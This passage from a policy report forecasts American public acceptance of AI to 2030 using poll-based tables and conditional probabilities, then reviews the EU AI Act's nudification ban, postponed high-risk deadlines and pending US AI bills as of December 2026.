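Support for AI could also keep falling long after it arrives, as support for GM food did in Europe. People can lose their jobs to AI or pay more for electricity even if they never use a chatbot, and few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. A disaster could reduce support much further, especially if nobody settles who was responsible, as happened after Japan's first heart transplant.

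But millions of people choose to use AI every day, whereas few shoppers ever asked for GM food. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). If Europeans see these notices and keep using the systems, that will be evidence against the forecast of growing rejection. Even if rejection did grow, it might not stop adoption, since American farmers kept planting GM crops that most of the public opposed.

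### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Pew's repeated question about concern and excitement is the best yardstick for these forecasts. It does not measure moral acceptance, so the table adds a question about whether creating AI is wrong, and measures of trust in companies and of AI authority. The thresholds are judgements, set far enough from today's levels that sampling error alone should not push a result across them.

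| Measure, among American adults | Latest result | Rising acceptance, 2030 | Lasting division, 2030 | Growing rejection, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% (June 2026) | Below 40% | 40% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Wrong to create AI whatever its benefits (Eom and colleagues) | 26.5% (October 2025) | Below 15% | 15% to 40% | Above 40% |
| Trust leaders of AI companies at least somewhat (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% (September 2026) | Above 40% | 15% to 40% | Below 15% |
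| AI should never help judges deliver verdicts (YouGov) | 49% (older survey) | Below 35% | 35% to 65% | Above 65% |

On Pew's measure, a reasonable estimate for June 2030 is a 20% chance of rising acceptance, 55% of lasting division and 25% of growing rejection. The first figure is well below 43% because AI lacks most of what IVF and transplants had in common and four years is a short time. Lasting division gets the most weight because concern has been steady since 2023, but the other two outcomes are still quite likely because concern rose sharply in the months before that.

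The measures of legitimacy may well diverge. Most plausibly, more people will accept using AI while most still distrust AI companies and reject AI authority.

Conditional forecasts are more informative because each tests a mechanism that seemed to matter in past cases. The probabilities below are also judgements, and each applies only if its condition is met.

| If this happens | Then expect this | Probability | When to check |
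|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, doctors are using a treatment for a common disease that most Americans know AI discovered | Pew's concern figure falls by at least five points, but trust in company leaders rises by less than five | 55% | June 2030 |
| By the end of 2028, Democrats and Republicans differ by more than 25 points on Pew's question | The national figure stays between 40% and 60% | 75% | June 2030 |
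| By the end of 2028, an accident or attack in which AI plays the main part kills at least 100 Americans | Pew's concern figure rises by at least eight points in its next survey | 65% | Within a year of the event |
| The same disaster happens, and no court or official inquiry settles who was responsible within two years | At least half of the rise in concern remains | 65% | Three years after the event |
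| By the end of 2029, the US government lets AI make final decisions on benefits with no appeal to a human | Most Americans oppose this, even if most use chatbots | 85% | End of 2030 |

### AI law in December 2026

The European Union has the most comprehensive AI law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and emotion recognition at work. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025.

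The AI Act's ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). From the same day, companies whose generative AI was on the EU market before August must mark its output as AI-made in a machine-readable form. Yet NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began.

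The EU has been slower to regulate more ordinary uses. AI systems that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan count as high-risk, and their makers were due to meet detailed requirements from August 2026. The amendments that added the nudification ban also postponed the main deadline to December 2027, and the deadline for some other systems to August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they only give the EU more time.

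In the United States, members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two drafts suggest what a compromise might contain:

- Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
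- A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

In September, alarm about AI led the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to press for a vote on their bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But bills on some of the biggest issues are still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

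The midterms may speed up AI legislation. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead them in the Senate, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained in a letter that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto them, so a law will probably need substantial Republican support.

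### What the record suggests about timing

Early moral objections were a poor predictor of when laws would come. The laws that came fastest were narrow bans on things almost nobody defended, such as human cloning. The EU's nudification ban fits this pattern, since it took effect less than six months after the European Parliament approved it. Widely used, profitable systems usually take longer to regulate because more people stand to lose from the rules.

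Public demand makes an American AI law more likely, but it isn't enough to predict when one will pass. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But governments often don't do what the majority wants, and passing a new law is harder than keeping an old one. A reasonable estimate is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 the United States will have a federal law requiring independent evaluation of the most capable models.

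A disaster would raise that chance, perhaps to 65%, but the courts might strike down a law that Congress passed in a hurry, as they did its 1996 ban on online indecency.
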